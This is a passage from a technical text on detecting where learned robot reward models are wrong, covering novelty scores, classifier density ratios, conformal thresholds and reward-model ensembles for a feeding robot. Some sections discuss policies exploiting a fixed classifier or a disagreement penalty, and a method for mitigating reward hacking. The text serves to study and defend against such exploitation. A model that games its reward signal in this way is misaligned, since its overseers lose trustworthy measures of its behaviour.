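3. The novelty score of a new state is the remaining mismatch, $u_{\mathrm{RND}}(z)=\lVert f_\theta(z)-g(z)\rVert^2$.

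The mismatch between $f_\theta$ and $g$ is usually small near the labelled states and larger elsewhere, because $f_\theta$ was trained to match $g$ only on the labelled states. However, $f_\theta$ can happen to extrapolate well, in which case a novel state gets a low score. The score also has no natural unit.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method whose score does have a unit. Each training state $z$ gets a random vector of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and a network $q$ is trained to predict the vector from the state. If the same state occurs $n$ times with different random vectors, the best prediction is their average. Each entry of that average has mean zero and variance $1/n$, so the expected value of $\lVert q(z)\rVert^2/d$ is $1/n$. A result of 1 suggests a state seen once, and 0.25 a state seen about four times. States never repeat exactly, but the network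 treats similar states alike, so the inverse of the result is an approximate count of similar training states.

### Density models and their blind spot

Another approach estimates the labelled density $\mu$ directly and uses $u(z)=-\log\hat\mu(z)$ as the score. Xu and colleagues train a network to predict a velocity $f_\theta$ that carries observations to standard normal noise in small steps. They score a new observation by taking a single full step, $Z=z+f_\theta(z,0)$, and computing $\lVert Z\rVert^2$. Familiar observations should land where normal noise usually lies, and unfamiliar ones farther out. Measuring likelihood under the noise distribution instead of the observation distribution avoids a correction for how the mapping stretches space, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

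Density models can also assign high density to very odd inputs, because in many dimensions the point of highest density is nothing like a typical sample. In three of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, each observation has 274 numbers. For standard normal noise of that size, $\lVert Z\rVert^2$ averages 274, with a standard deviation of about 23. The density at the centre is about $10^{59}$ times the density at a typical point, yet practically no samples land near it. If a flat grey frame from a failed camera happened to map close to the centre, it would get the lowest novelty score. Xu and colleagues raise an alarm only for high scores, but checking for unusually low scores as well would catch this case.

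### A classifier that estimates the density ratio

The scores so far need no new rollouts for training. Once the engineer has a batch of them, a classifier can estimate the density ratio itself. Train it on equal numbers of labelled and new states to output the probability $c(z)$ that a state is new. Among all the states at $z$, the share that are new is

$$c(z)=\frac{d^\pi(z)}{d^\pi(z)+\mu(z)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(z)=\frac{d^\pi(z)}{\mu(z)}=\frac{c(z)}{1-c(z)}.$$

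When the classifier is trained on equal numbers of new and labelled states, its output $c$ gives a density ratio of $c/(1-c)$, so an output of 0.5 means a ratio of 1 and an output of 0.95 means a ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. With four times as many new states as labelled ones in training, $c/(1-c)$ is four times too high, and dividing it by four corrects it.

The same outputs give an estimate of the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the states the policy visits:

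$$\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\Vert\,\mu)=\sum_z d^\pi(z)\log w(z)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{c(z_j)}{1-c(z_j)},$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_N$ are new states that the classifier did not train on. Suppose the classifier knows only whether the feeding robot approached from the front. For approaches from the side or behind, the density ratio of 15 gives an ideal output of 0.94, and for frontal approaches the ratio of 0.71 gives 0.42. With 30% of new rollouts coming from the side or behind, the divergence is $0.3\log 15+0.7\log 0.71$, or about 0.58.

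Large divergence estimates are less reliable. Tien and colleagues measured a divergence of 45.7, which as an average log ratio would mean a typical density ratio near $10^{20}$. No sample of states could establish a ratio that large. Such a value is better read as a sign that the classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly.

A classifier can detect drift that distance-based scores miss. Suppose the labelled spoon positions are equally common, and a later policy always stays at $x=0.1$. That position is labelled, so the nearest-neighbour score doesn't change. But the density ratio there is 10, and the divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. This drift is less worrying for the reward model because there are labels at 0.1, but its accuracy on everything the policy does now depends on those labels.

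The classifier's weakness is that it can use any difference between the labelled and new rollouts to tell them apart. If the labelled ones were recorded in the morning and the new ones in the afternoon, the angle of the sunlight could be enough.

### Setting a threshold on whole rollouts

A threshold applied to single frames flags too many rollouts. If 5% of labelled frames exceeded it and frames were independent, a 100-frame rollout would have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one such frame. Each rollout should therefore get one score, usually its highest frame score or its highest average over a short window.

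The threshold then comes from the scores of $M$ labelled rollouts that were not used to fit the scoring function, sorted from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\delta$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$. With 100 held-out rollouts and $\delta=0.05$, that is the 96th. If a new rollout comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Only 5 of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is just under 5%. This method, called conformal prediction, needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

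Römer and colleagues prove this guarantee for a threshold on each rollout's highest score. A 95% threshold needs at least 19 held-out rollouts, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of scores. Their two real-robot tasks had 10 each. They also fitted the score and set the threshold on the same rollouts, so the proof does not strictly apply, though they report that this worked well in practice. The guarantee limits false alarms on unchanged behaviour but does not bound how many novel rollouts the detector will miss.

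The split between fitting and held-out data must keep each rollout whole, because neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. If an engineer splits the frames at random, a held-out frame's nearest neighbour is a tenth of a second away in the same rollout, at a distance close to zero. The threshold is then far too low, and nearly every new rollout exceeds it. A random split can also make a classifier show false drift. The classifier can memorise the colour of the person's jumper in each rollout and use it to tell whether a held-out frame is from the labelled or the new rollouts, even if the same policy produced both. When several rollouts share a person, a room and a morning, it is better to keep the whole session on one side of the split.

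### Testing whether the policy as a whole has drifted

Suppose the engineer sets the distance threshold so that 95% of held-out labelled rollouts fall below it, then records 400 new rollouts. If nothing had changed, about 20 should exceed the threshold. If 100 do, then those 100 count as novel and the other 300 as familiar.

Chance can't explain the excess. If the threshold passed exactly 95% of unchanged behaviour, the count would vary around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4. A threshold set on only 100 held-out rollouts is itself uncertain, which raises the standard deviation to about 10. A count of 100 is still about 8 standard deviations above the expected 20.

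We can tell from the count that something changed, but not reliably which rollouts differ from the labelled ones. Probably 15 to 20 of the 100 exceed the threshold by chance. An approach from behind the head may score as familiar because it passes close to one of the 8 labelled unusual rollouts, and a frontal approach may score as novel just because the person is wearing a new bib.

A second test is to train a classifier to distinguish labelled rollouts from new ones, using some of each, and measure its accuracy on the rest. With equal numbers of each and no drift, accuracy should be near 50%. Shuffling the "labelled" and "new" tags among whole rollouts and retraining, a few hundred times, shows how much accuracy varies by chance. This test detects the hovering spoon, which the count of novel rollouts would miss.

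Neither test shows whether the policy or the room has changed. The engineer can find out by rerunning the old policy under current conditions, which takes robot time but no new labels. If its rollouts also exceed the threshold, the cause is a change in the lighting, camera or furniture.

### How well such scores have worked on robots

Recent robot studies use these scores to detect a policy's failures while it runs. Most report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%.

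Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real tasks with a two-armed robot, using 95% thresholds. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score was picked afterwards, while an engineer has to choose one in advance. Their flow-based density score was most often the best, and RND was close behind in simulation.

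False alarms became severe on the real robot when the starting conditions changed, for example when a green towel replaced the usual white or grey one. With thresholds set under the original conditions, some detectors flagged nearly every successful rollout. Thresholds set on successes from the new conditions were meant to correct this, but they require collecting those successes first. Xu and colleagues also note that many of the successes were slow or jerky, so perhaps some of the alarms were justified.

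Römer and colleagues varied the set-up in five tasks, two of them on real robots. When they changed the block sizes and box positions in a sorting task, the policy still succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 89% in the usual set-up. A perfect novelty detector would flag every altered run, so more than half of those alarms would be false. Across all five tasks, a detector based on distance to cluster centres raised false alarms in 76% of successful rollouts.

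To reduce false alarms, they raised an alarm only when an RND score was high and the policy was also uncertain about its next actions. This caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes. Raising an alarm when either signal was high caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. The 35% figure came from a sensitive, time-varying threshold, to which the 5% style of guarantee doesn't apply. A single fixed threshold flagged only 13% of successes but caught 59% of failures.

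*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these scores on three policies that take camera images and a written instruction. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, first on tasks the detector had data from, then on new tasks. The last row is the paper's own detector, a classifier trained on successful and failed rollouts.

| Score | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, simulated | π0.5, simulated | π0.5, real kitchen tasks |
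|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67, then 51 | 79, then 63 | 64, then 61 | 78, then 63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76, then 64 | 58, then 62 | 54, then 70 | 69, then 64 |
| Cluster centres | 53, then 49 | 59, then 46 | 64, then 62 | 54, then 57 |
| RND | 53, then 51 | 71, then 52 | 63, then 55 | 68, then 62 |
| Flow-based density | 66, then 55 | 79, then 68 | 62, then 67 | 90, then 84 |
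| Classifier trained on failures | 85, then 83 | 89, then 89 | 86, then 71 | 97, then 97 |

No novelty score did best in every setting. Nearest neighbours did best of the five scores on familiar tasks with OpenVLA and worst with π0. Most scores did worse on new tasks, though two improved in the third column. In simulation, results often varied by 3 to 10 points between random seeds, so small differences mean little. Park and colleagues also gave the novelty detectors data from failed rollouts, so the comparison favours those detectors more than it appears to.

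These comparisons all concern policy failure, and none measured whether a novelty score predicts the error of a learned reward. A policy can fail in a state that the reward model scores correctly, such as a spill similar to ones raters have already rated low, or complete the task in a way that the reward model badly misjudges. The studies do show that novelty scores can detect changes in real robot data and that false alarms are common, but the scores might well rank differently if they were tested on finding reward errors.

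### Harmless novelty and familiar states in the wrong order

New lighting is the standard example of harmless novelty. Some methods identify the kind of change before deciding how to respond. *VLA-Scope* (2026) trains classifiers to recognise seven predefined kinds of change in the robot's input and uses a separate model to predict failure. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes visual novelty from ambiguous instructions and from instructions that don't match the scene. Both approaches help most with anticipated changes.

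*VLA-FAIL* (2026) evaluates each of its six real tasks in about 50 familiar and 30 novel set-ups, and the robot can complete the task in all of them. Because a novel set-up never makes failure inevitable, this is a fairer test of whether a detector responds to failure or only to the new layout.

In reward learning, a lighting change that is harmless to the policy may still cause errors in a reward model that scores camera images. A simple way to check is to darken the video of an old rollout slightly and score it again. A rater would judge both versions the same, so a large change in score is an error of the reward model.

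The opposite problem arises when every state is familiar but the order is wrong. Suppose all labelled rollouts move the spoon from 1.0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1, and a new policy moves it from 0.1 back to 1.0. Every position has already been labelled, so comparing single positions misses the reversal. Comparing pairs of consecutive positions by Euclidean distance misses it too, because the new pair (0.1, 0.2) is 0.14 from the labelled pair (0.2, 0.1), as far apart as neighbouring labelled pairs are. Mahalanobis distance on the pairs would catch the reversal, because it accounts for the second position always being 0.1 lower than the first in the labelled data. Adding the spoon's velocity as a separate feature, scaled by its usual spread, would also work.

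Huang and colleagues account for the order of events by making the familiarity score depend on the time step. An open gripper is normal before the robot grasps an object but a bad sign after it should have lifted one. They test how well the score ranks failed rollouts below successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On three simulated task suites, their method reached 0.876, compared with 0.571 for DeepSVDD, which learns a single region around successful behaviour and ignores time. They need some rollouts with known outcomes to convert the score into a probability of success, but the conversion does not change how rollouts rank within a suite.

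When adding the time step to a novelty score improves failure detection, part of the gain may come from elapsed time alone. Failed rollouts tend to run longer, and few successful demonstrations contain very late steps, so a late step can look unfamiliar whatever the robot is doing. Römer and colleagues found that scores accumulated over a whole rollout detected failures mainly by their length. In a retrospective test by Huang and colleagues, an expert policy briefly took over in the 10% of rollouts with the highest learned risk scores, and success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Handing over at a fixed time in 9% of rollouts gave 91.0%. With more help available, the fixed time did better, reaching 94.0% at a help rate of 27%, against 92.0% for the learned risk score at 30%. An engineer who adds the time step to a novelty score should therefore compare it with a baseline that uses only elapsed time.

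## Using disagreement among reward models as a warning

A novelty score compares only inputs, so new wallpaper can raise it as much as a spoon behind the head. Ensemble disagreement compares predicted rewards instead. The engineer trains several reward models on the same labels and measures how much their scores for a new rollout differ. Models that fit the labels should give similar scores where the labels determine the reward, but their scores can differ elsewhere.

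Disagreement among reward models is a sign of a coverage gap. But an ensemble contains only a few of the many reward functions that fit the labels, so it can miss a gap when its members happen to agree.

### Building the ensemble

The easiest way to make the members of an ensemble differ is to give each one a different random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training labels. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained three reward models on the same comparisons, with different initial weights and random batches.

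Resampling the labels also adds variety. Each member trains on $n$ comparisons drawn with replacement from the original $n$, which leaves out about 37% of them. Nearly every member still trains on every rollout, though, because raters usually judge each rollout several times. If a rollout appears in ten comparisons, only about one resampled set in 22,000 omits all ten. Resampling whole rollouts and keeping only the comparisons between those drawn gives the members different states to learn from. For the feeding robot, each member would then train on about 5 of the 8 unusual rollouts.

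The members can also have different architectures or different inputs, such as a second camera.

Training several full networks takes a lot of compute, so many ensembles share most of one network (the trunk) and give each member only a small final part (a head). *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for language models, includes both these heads and adapters (small trainable additions to the layers of a frozen network). Its training loss penalises each member for moving far from its own random starting weights, to keep the members different. But heads can only disagree about information that the trunk passes on. If a frozen image encoder gives the same output for a spoon at the lips and a spoon at the cheek, each head will give both the same score.

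Members can also become more similar as training goes on. Merk, Geles and colleagues tried to counter this in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, where they trained drones to fly loops using five reward models. Before each retraining, they reset the member that did worst on the newest comparisons. They also added a loss term that pulls the average spread on the labelled data towards 0.05. Because this term largely sets the spread on labelled rollouts, an engineer has to compare the spread on new rollouts with that level rather than with zero.

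### Measuring the spread

With $K$ reward models $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_K$, the usual measure is the standard deviation of their scores:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat r_k(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat r_k(s,a)-\bar r(s,a)\big)^2}.$$

For a whole rollout, it is better to add up each ensemble member's rewards, then take the standard deviation of the totals. Merk and colleagues combine the spreads of single steps as if errors at different steps were independent, but a systematic mistake repeats at every step. If the spread is 0.1 per step and each member's error stays the same for ten steps, the totals have a standard deviation of 1.0, while the independence assumption gives 0.32.

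The other common measure is the spread of predicted preferences. Each member uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the probability $p_k$ that a rater prefers the first of two clips. The engineer then takes the standard deviation of these probabilities or counts how many members favour each clip. A constant added to a member's reward cancels out when the clips are of equal length, which is an advantage. But probabilities bunch near 0 and 1, so members with quite different rewards can make nearly the same confident prediction.

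### Why the scores need aligning first

Suppose three members of a reward-model ensemble have learned $-x$, $-x+3$ and $-x-3$. They make the same prediction for every comparison between clips of equal length, but the standard deviation of their scores is 3 everywhere because their constant offsets differ. *RewardUQ* describes correcting for these offsets as a step that engineers often overlook, and adds a training penalty that keeps each member's scores centred around zero.

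Differences in scale cause a subtler problem. In the signed-distance example from the feeding robot, suppose three members have learned $-0.9x$, $-1.0x$ and $-1.1x$ (invented, like the rest of the example). All three are wrong behind the head. Their spread depends on how the engineer aligns them:

| Treatment of the scores | Spread at $x=1.0$, labelled | Spread at $x=-0.5$, behind the head |
|---|---|---|
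| None | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Centred on the labelled states | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| Centred, then rescaled | 0 | 0 |

Without alignment, the members disagree less behind the head than at a labelled position, but only because their three lines cross at $x=0$, and the comparisons don't determine where they cross. Centring aligns the members by subtracting each one's average score over the labelled positions, whose mean is $x=0.55$. The lines then cross at that mean, in the middle of the labelled data, and the spread grows with distance from it, so the spread can serve as a warning.

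Rescaling divides each member's scores by their standard deviation over the labelled states. This is useful because, if the raters never contradict themselves, training can keep increasing a reward model's scale indefinitely, so the member that trained longest has the largest scores. Such differences in scale carry little information about the reward. But the warning in the second row of the table came entirely from them. After rescaling, the three members are the same function, and disagreement is zero at every position.

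Predicted preferences give no better warning. In the earlier comparison of ten-step clips at $-0.5$ and $0.1$, all three members predict a more than 99.5% chance that the clip with the spoon behind the head wins.

Liang, Shu and colleagues limit the scale differently, by passing each network's output through a function that squeezes it between -1 and 1. This can hide disagreement at the extremes. Outputs of 3, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of 1.0, but after squeezing they all lie above 0.99 and their standard deviation is about 0.003. A policy trained to maximize the score will tend to end up in states with such high outputs.

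### Why agreement is no proof of coverage

Low disagreement can mean that the labels determine the reward, or that similar networks extrapolate in the same wrong way. Adding members to the ensemble reduces the second risk only slowly. If each member independently had a 90% chance of learning the signed distance, all five members of an ensemble would learn it 59% of the time. Members with the same architecture, inputs and labels aren't independent, so the real chance that all five learn it is probably higher.

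Training reward models with different seeds is sometimes enough to make them disagree. In the gridworlds of Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, the learned reward varied with the seed, so an ensemble of those models would have disagreed. The signed distance is harder for an ensemble to detect if nearly every network learns it.

A different architecture can help if it makes the right alternative easy to learn. For example, we can replace one of three identical $-x$ members with one that takes the absolute distance as input and learns $-|x|$. All three still agree exactly on the frontal rollouts, but at $x=-0.5$ two members give +0.5 and the third gives -0.5, a standard deviation of 0.58.

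A Bayesian method covered by *RewardUQ* shows why the inputs matter so much. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features $z$, and computes the uncertainty from a formula instead of training several members. For the difference in reward between two states, whose features differ by $\Delta z$, this gives

$$u(\Delta z)=\sqrt{\Delta z^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{comparisons}}(z^{+}-z^{-})(z^{+}-z^{-})^{\top},$$

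where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the features of the preferred and the rejected behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method assumes small weights before seeing any labels.

In this example, the feeding robot's reward model has two features, the signed position $x$ and the distance $|x|$. In front of the face, both always change by the same amount, so the frontal comparisons constrain the sum of the two weights but not how it is divided between them. With $\lambda=1$ and squared differences in $x$ that add up to 100 over all comparisons, the uncertainty about how $x=-0.5$ compares with the labelled mean is 0.71, against 0.045 for $x=1.0$. If the engineer removes the distance feature and keeps the same labels, the uncertainty at $-0.5$ falls to 0.10 because the model can no longer represent the correct reward.

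Varying the members' architectures and inputs should help when at least one member can easily learn what the others miss. None of the experiments in this section tests this directly, because each ensemble uses only one architecture. One drawback is that a member that fits the labels badly will disagree with the others everywhere. A sensible rule is to keep a member only if it predicts held-out comparisons about as well as the rest.

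An ensemble of the usual kind can't detect some errors. If every member uses the camera that can't see the lips from the side, for example, they will all make the same mistake. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) draws on an older distinction between noise, uncertainty about a model's parameters, and a model that is inadequate for the task. Singh points out that the spread among members measures at most the uncertainty about parameters. The members can therefore agree perfectly and still share a reward-model error of the kind defined earlier.

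### Too few labels or noisy labels

When an ensemble's average prediction is 50%, its members may disagree about which clip is better, or they may all predict that raters will split evenly. More labels would fix the disagreement between members, called epistemic uncertainty, but not the split among raters, called aleatoric uncertainty.

Let $p_k$ be member $k$'s predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip, and $\bar p$ the average over members. The variance of a rater's answer splits exactly into two parts:

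$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k}(p_k-\bar p)^2}_{\text{disagreement among members}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k}p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{expected label noise}}.$$

The same split works with entropy, $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is. The entropy of the average prediction, minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, is the part due to disagreement:

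$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k}H(p_k).$$

An ensemble might have one member that has learned $-x$ and another that has learned $-|x|$. For ten-step clips at $-0.5$ and $0.1$, they predict that the first is preferred with probabilities of 99.8% and 1.8%, which average 51%. Of the total variance of 0.25, 0.24 is disagreement and 0.01 is label noise. In bits, disagreement accounts for 0.92 out of 1.00. For two equally good frontal clips, both members predict 50%, and all of the uncertainty is label noise. A single reward model that predicted 50% for both pairs could not distinguish these cases.

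Separating a lack of labels from noise depends on assumptions about where the noise comes from. *RewardUQ* uses the usual Bradley-Terry assumption that the true reward is a fixed number and all randomness is in the rater's choice. It therefore attributes any spread in the ensemble members' rewards to a lack of labels. Other methods predict a mean and a variance for each reward, which treats some of the noise as part of the reward and moves the predicted preferences closer to 50%.

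Noisy labels can also make ensemble members disagree when there are few labels. Suppose raters split evenly on one kind of comparison. With ten labels, the share favouring the first clip will vary by about 16 percentage points between resampled training sets, so the members will fit different values. With a thousand labels, the share varies by less than 2 points, so the members fit similar values and the remaining uncertainty is mostly label noise. High disagreement on familiar rollouts may therefore mean that raters find them hard to judge and have judged few of them.

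Neither part of the formula detects a mistake that all the reward models share. When every model gives the spoon behind the head a 99.8% chance of winning, both disagreement and expected noise are close to zero. The noise term is also extrapolated in states no rater has labelled, because no one has observed how consistently people judge them.

### How well the spread tracks error

Singh's test on robot data is detailed, but it uses a dynamics model, which predicts the robot's next state rather than its reward. Singh examined a published ensemble for a four-legged robot, whose five members share a trunk and have 89% of their parameters in common. Over 100 predicted steps, the spread of their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the prediction errors, where 1 means the same order.

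The spread was far too small. At one step, the average error was 8.3 times the spread, and only 16% of true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution. No single correction factor would work at every horizon, because restoring 68% would have required multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. These results come from one robot with one gait, and the published ensemble may have been trained on the same data that Singh used to test it.

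Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them on held-out episodes. Using separately trained networks instead of heads on a shared trunk brought the spread closer to the error by a factor of 1.8. But the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, and when Singh matched the capacity, the test was too small to confirm the gain. This weak evidence is the closest we have here on whether more varied ensemble members help.

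The spread among reward models can serve as a warning if it ranks errors well, even if its scale is wrong. The engineer can set a threshold on held-out labelled rollouts, as with novelty scores, without knowing how large an error any score implies. A wrong scale matters more when the spread is used in the policy's reward.

Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which disagreement persists outside the training data. Their method, PLATO, trains a policy on a range of simulated tasks from fixed data, and uses an ensemble that predicts both the next state and the reward. The theorem concerns one input and any chosen moment $t_0$ in training. Let $\Delta_0$ be the disagreement at that input at time $t_0$, measured as the root-mean-square distance of the members' predictions from their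 average. Let $D$ be the total distance the members' parameters move after $t_0$, again as a root mean square, and let $L$ limit how much a prediction can change per unit of parameter movement. Then:

$$\text{if }\Delta_0>LD,\quad\text{the disagreement never falls below }\Delta_0-LD.$$

Each member's prediction can change by at most $L$ times the distance its parameters move, so the members' disagreement can shrink by at most $LD$. With an initial disagreement of 0.5, $L=0.1$ and $D=3$, at least 0.2 remains.

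The theorem does not guarantee that members disagree at $t_0$. If they extrapolate alike at that point, as the three rescaled signed-distance models do, then $\Delta_0$ is zero and the condition fails. The theorem also does not relate the size of the disagreement to the size of the error. For large networks, $L$ may be so large that the condition rarely holds until training has almost stopped.

The measurements are more encouraging. On a simulated hopping robot with varying friction, disagreement averaged 13 times higher on tasks outside the training range than inside it. On a running robot with varying target speeds, it was 4 times higher. During training, the hopping robot's disagreement on the training tasks fell by a factor of 7 to 8, while disagreement outside the range stayed at least 11.5 times above the final level on training tasks. Jeong and colleagues also compared disagreement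 with distance from the training tasks, using a four-legged robot that walks in different directions. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.55 with how hard a task was for an ordinarily trained agent, while distance had a correlation of -0.02. In that one case, disagreement provided information about difficulty that a distance-based novelty score would not have.

*RewardUQ*, the broadest comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models trained on preferences, used language models. It compared four methods, including ensembles of heads and ensembles of adapters. It counted a prediction as confident when the two answers' score ranges did not overlap, then gave credit for confident correct predictions and subtracted for confident wrong ones. No method was best throughout. Methods that relied on a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model.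 Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The comparison trained no policies, so it doesn't show how the estimates behave once a policy has optimised the reward. Its results also may not carry over to robots.

### A bonus for exploring

Some methods add the spread to the reward, so that the policy seeks out states where the reward models disagree. RUNE, the method of Liang, Shu and colleagues, trains the policy on

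$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)+\beta_t\,u(s,a),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

so the bonus fades as training goes on. The idea is that unfamiliar behaviour gives raters more informative clips to judge, and their labels then reduce the disagreement. On simulated manipulation tasks, with a program standing in for the rater, RUNE usually matched or improved on the same algorithm without the bonus. With 5,000 comparisons, success at opening a drawer rose from 94% to 99%, and success at sweeping an object into place rose from 80% to 90%. Each figure comes from five runs, and some differences amount to a single run. Success at unlocking a door, for example, rose from 66% to 80%, with standard deviations of about 40 points.

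Merk and colleagues used a similar bonus for their drones, and their results show that its effect depends heavily on the ensemble. In simulation, with 1,000 synthetic comparisons, adding the bonus lowered the average best return on a looping manoeuvre from 281.0 to 153.9. When they also reset one ensemble member before each retraining, the return rose to 382.4, not far from the 432.4 achieved with a hand-designed reward. They explain that resets keep the members different enough for their disagreement to be informative. That is plausible, but the results come from three seeds, with standard deviations of 81 to 191. On a simulated walking robot, the bonus alone raised the score from 777.5 to 829.4, and adding resets lowered it slightly.

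A bonus makes sense only if raters will label the states the policy finds. Otherwise it just encourages the policy to go where its reward is least reliable. On a real feeding robot, it would also lead the arm to explore behind a person's head, so this exploration should be done in a simulator or with a mannequin.

### A penalty for caution

When no more labels are coming, the engineer can subtract the spread from the score instead. In the ensemble with two $-x$ members and one $-|x|$ member, the average score at $x=-0.5$, behind the head, is 0.17 and the spread is 0.58, while both are zero at the mouth. With a weight of 1, a bonus raises the score behind the head to 0.74, which pulls the policy further toward that position. A penalty lowers it to -0.41, so the mouth scores higher and the policy is drawn there. If all three members had learned $-x$, the spread would be zero, the score would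 stay at +0.5, and the penalty would have no effect.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, present UA-PbRL, a method that bases its caution on how often raters have compared each trajectory rather than on disagreement among reward models. It uses a beta distribution to describe the chance that a trajectory beats an average one, with two parameters that act as counts of wins and losses. Two wins and one loss give an average of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.24, while 200 wins and 100 losses give the same average with a standard deviation of only 0.03. A reward model then learns a distribution of rewards from these estimates, and the policy maximises the average of its worst outcomes.

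In a simulated task where a four-legged robot must walk past a risky region, the robot spent 58.4 time steps per episode in that region when trained with standard preference learning, compared with 51.2 for an ensemble with a similarly cautious objective and 21.8 for UA-PbRL. UA-PbRL's mean reward was slightly lower than that of standard preference learning (-1,896 against -1,815), but its average over the worst tenth of episodes was much better (-2,215 against -3,092). However, the set-up favours UA-PbRL because it links danger to scarce comparisons by design. Xu, Yue and colleagues added noise to the robot's movements in the risky region, which made trajectories there more varied, so each received fewer comparisons. In the feeding task, a count of comparisons would correctly show that approaches from behind were rarely judged, but a network that estimates counts for unseen trajectories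 has to extrapolate, as any other network does.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two sources of uncertainty. The method, UARD, scores an action by

$$J(s,a)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and spread of an ensemble that estimates the long-term value of actions, so its members are not reward models. The term $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated annotators, and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

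UARD is justified by an explicit assumption that uncertainty bounds misspecification, meaning that the expected size of the reward error is at most $f(\sigma_m,\sigma_h)$ for some function $f$ that increases with both kinds of uncertainty. In the signed-distance example, suppose the ensemble agrees perfectly and the annotators would too if asked. At $x=-0.5$ the error is 1.0 while both uncertainties are zero, so $f(0,0)$ must be at least 1.0. Because $f$ is increasing, the bound is then at least 1.0 everywhere, including states where the reward is exactly right. The assumption still holds formally, but it can't be used to tell which rewards to trust. The same problem arises when every ensemble member uses a camera that can't see the lips, or when annotators share a misconception.

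Dividing by the uncertainty causes another problem when values are negative. The feeding robot's true reward is never above zero. If an uncertain action has a value of -0.4 and the denominator is 2, its score becomes -0.2, so the uncertainty makes the action look better. Singha proves that greater uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values. Because comparisons between clips of equal length don't fix the reward's zero point, an arbitrary constant can determine whether this formula discourages or encourages uncertain actions. Subtracting the spread avoids this problem.

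The main experiment uses small gridworlds with trap squares that give a misleading reward. On a 10-by-10 grid, UARD visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 94% fewer than the 4,290 visits by a standard algorithm. Its average reward was also lower, at 1.2 compared with 166. Singha reasonably attributes this to avoiding the traps' reward, but a low reward alone doesn't show that the agent completed its task. Another comparison on a grid of the same size gives UARD's count as 10 instead of 274, so the exact figures should be read with caution. An ensemble should also come to agree about the value of a trap that the agent visits often, so the useful warning may have come mostly from the simulated annotators.

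A policy can also exploit a disagreement penalty when the ensemble is fixed, just as a policy exploited the fixed classifier of Tien and colleagues. A policy trained on $\bar r-\beta u$ moves towards states where the members agree on a score that is too high, so its rollouts will show little disagreement even if their rewards are wrong. If disagreement earns a bonus instead, the policy learns to visit states of high disagreement, and the engineer will see more warnings than ordinary drift would cause. An engineer who uses disagreement in training should therefore monitor the policy with a separate ensemble that plays no part in its reward. This ensemble should preferably have different inputs, since two sets of identical networks are likely to share their mistakes.

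## Choosing new rollouts for raters to label and retraining on them

Engineers can use novelty scores and ensemble disagreement to find where a reward model may be wrong, but a rater has to confirm it. Raters have time to label only some of the new rollouts, so the engineer should choose them according to what the labels are for. The engineer needs randomly drawn rollouts to measure how often the reward model is wrong, but can usually repair it faster with rollouts that look suspicious.

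### Measuring the error

The engineer compared the novelty scores of the feeding robot's 400 new rollouts with the threshold and classed 300 as familiar and 100 as novel. Suppose raters pass or fail 50 randomly chosen rollouts from each group. The engineer converts the reward model's scores into pass or fail verdicts using a cut-off fixed in advance. These verdicts are wrong on 5 of the 50 familiar rollouts and 25 of the 50 novel ones. All numbers in this example are invented.

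The error rates are therefore 10% and 50%. Familiar rollouts make up 75% of the policy's behaviour and novel ones 25%, so the overall error rate is

$$\hat e=0.75\times0.10+0.25\times0.50=0.20,$$

with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.75^2\times\frac{0.10\times0.90}{50}+0.25^2\times\frac{0.50\times0.50}{50}}\approx0.04.$$

The true rate probably lies between about 13% and 27%.

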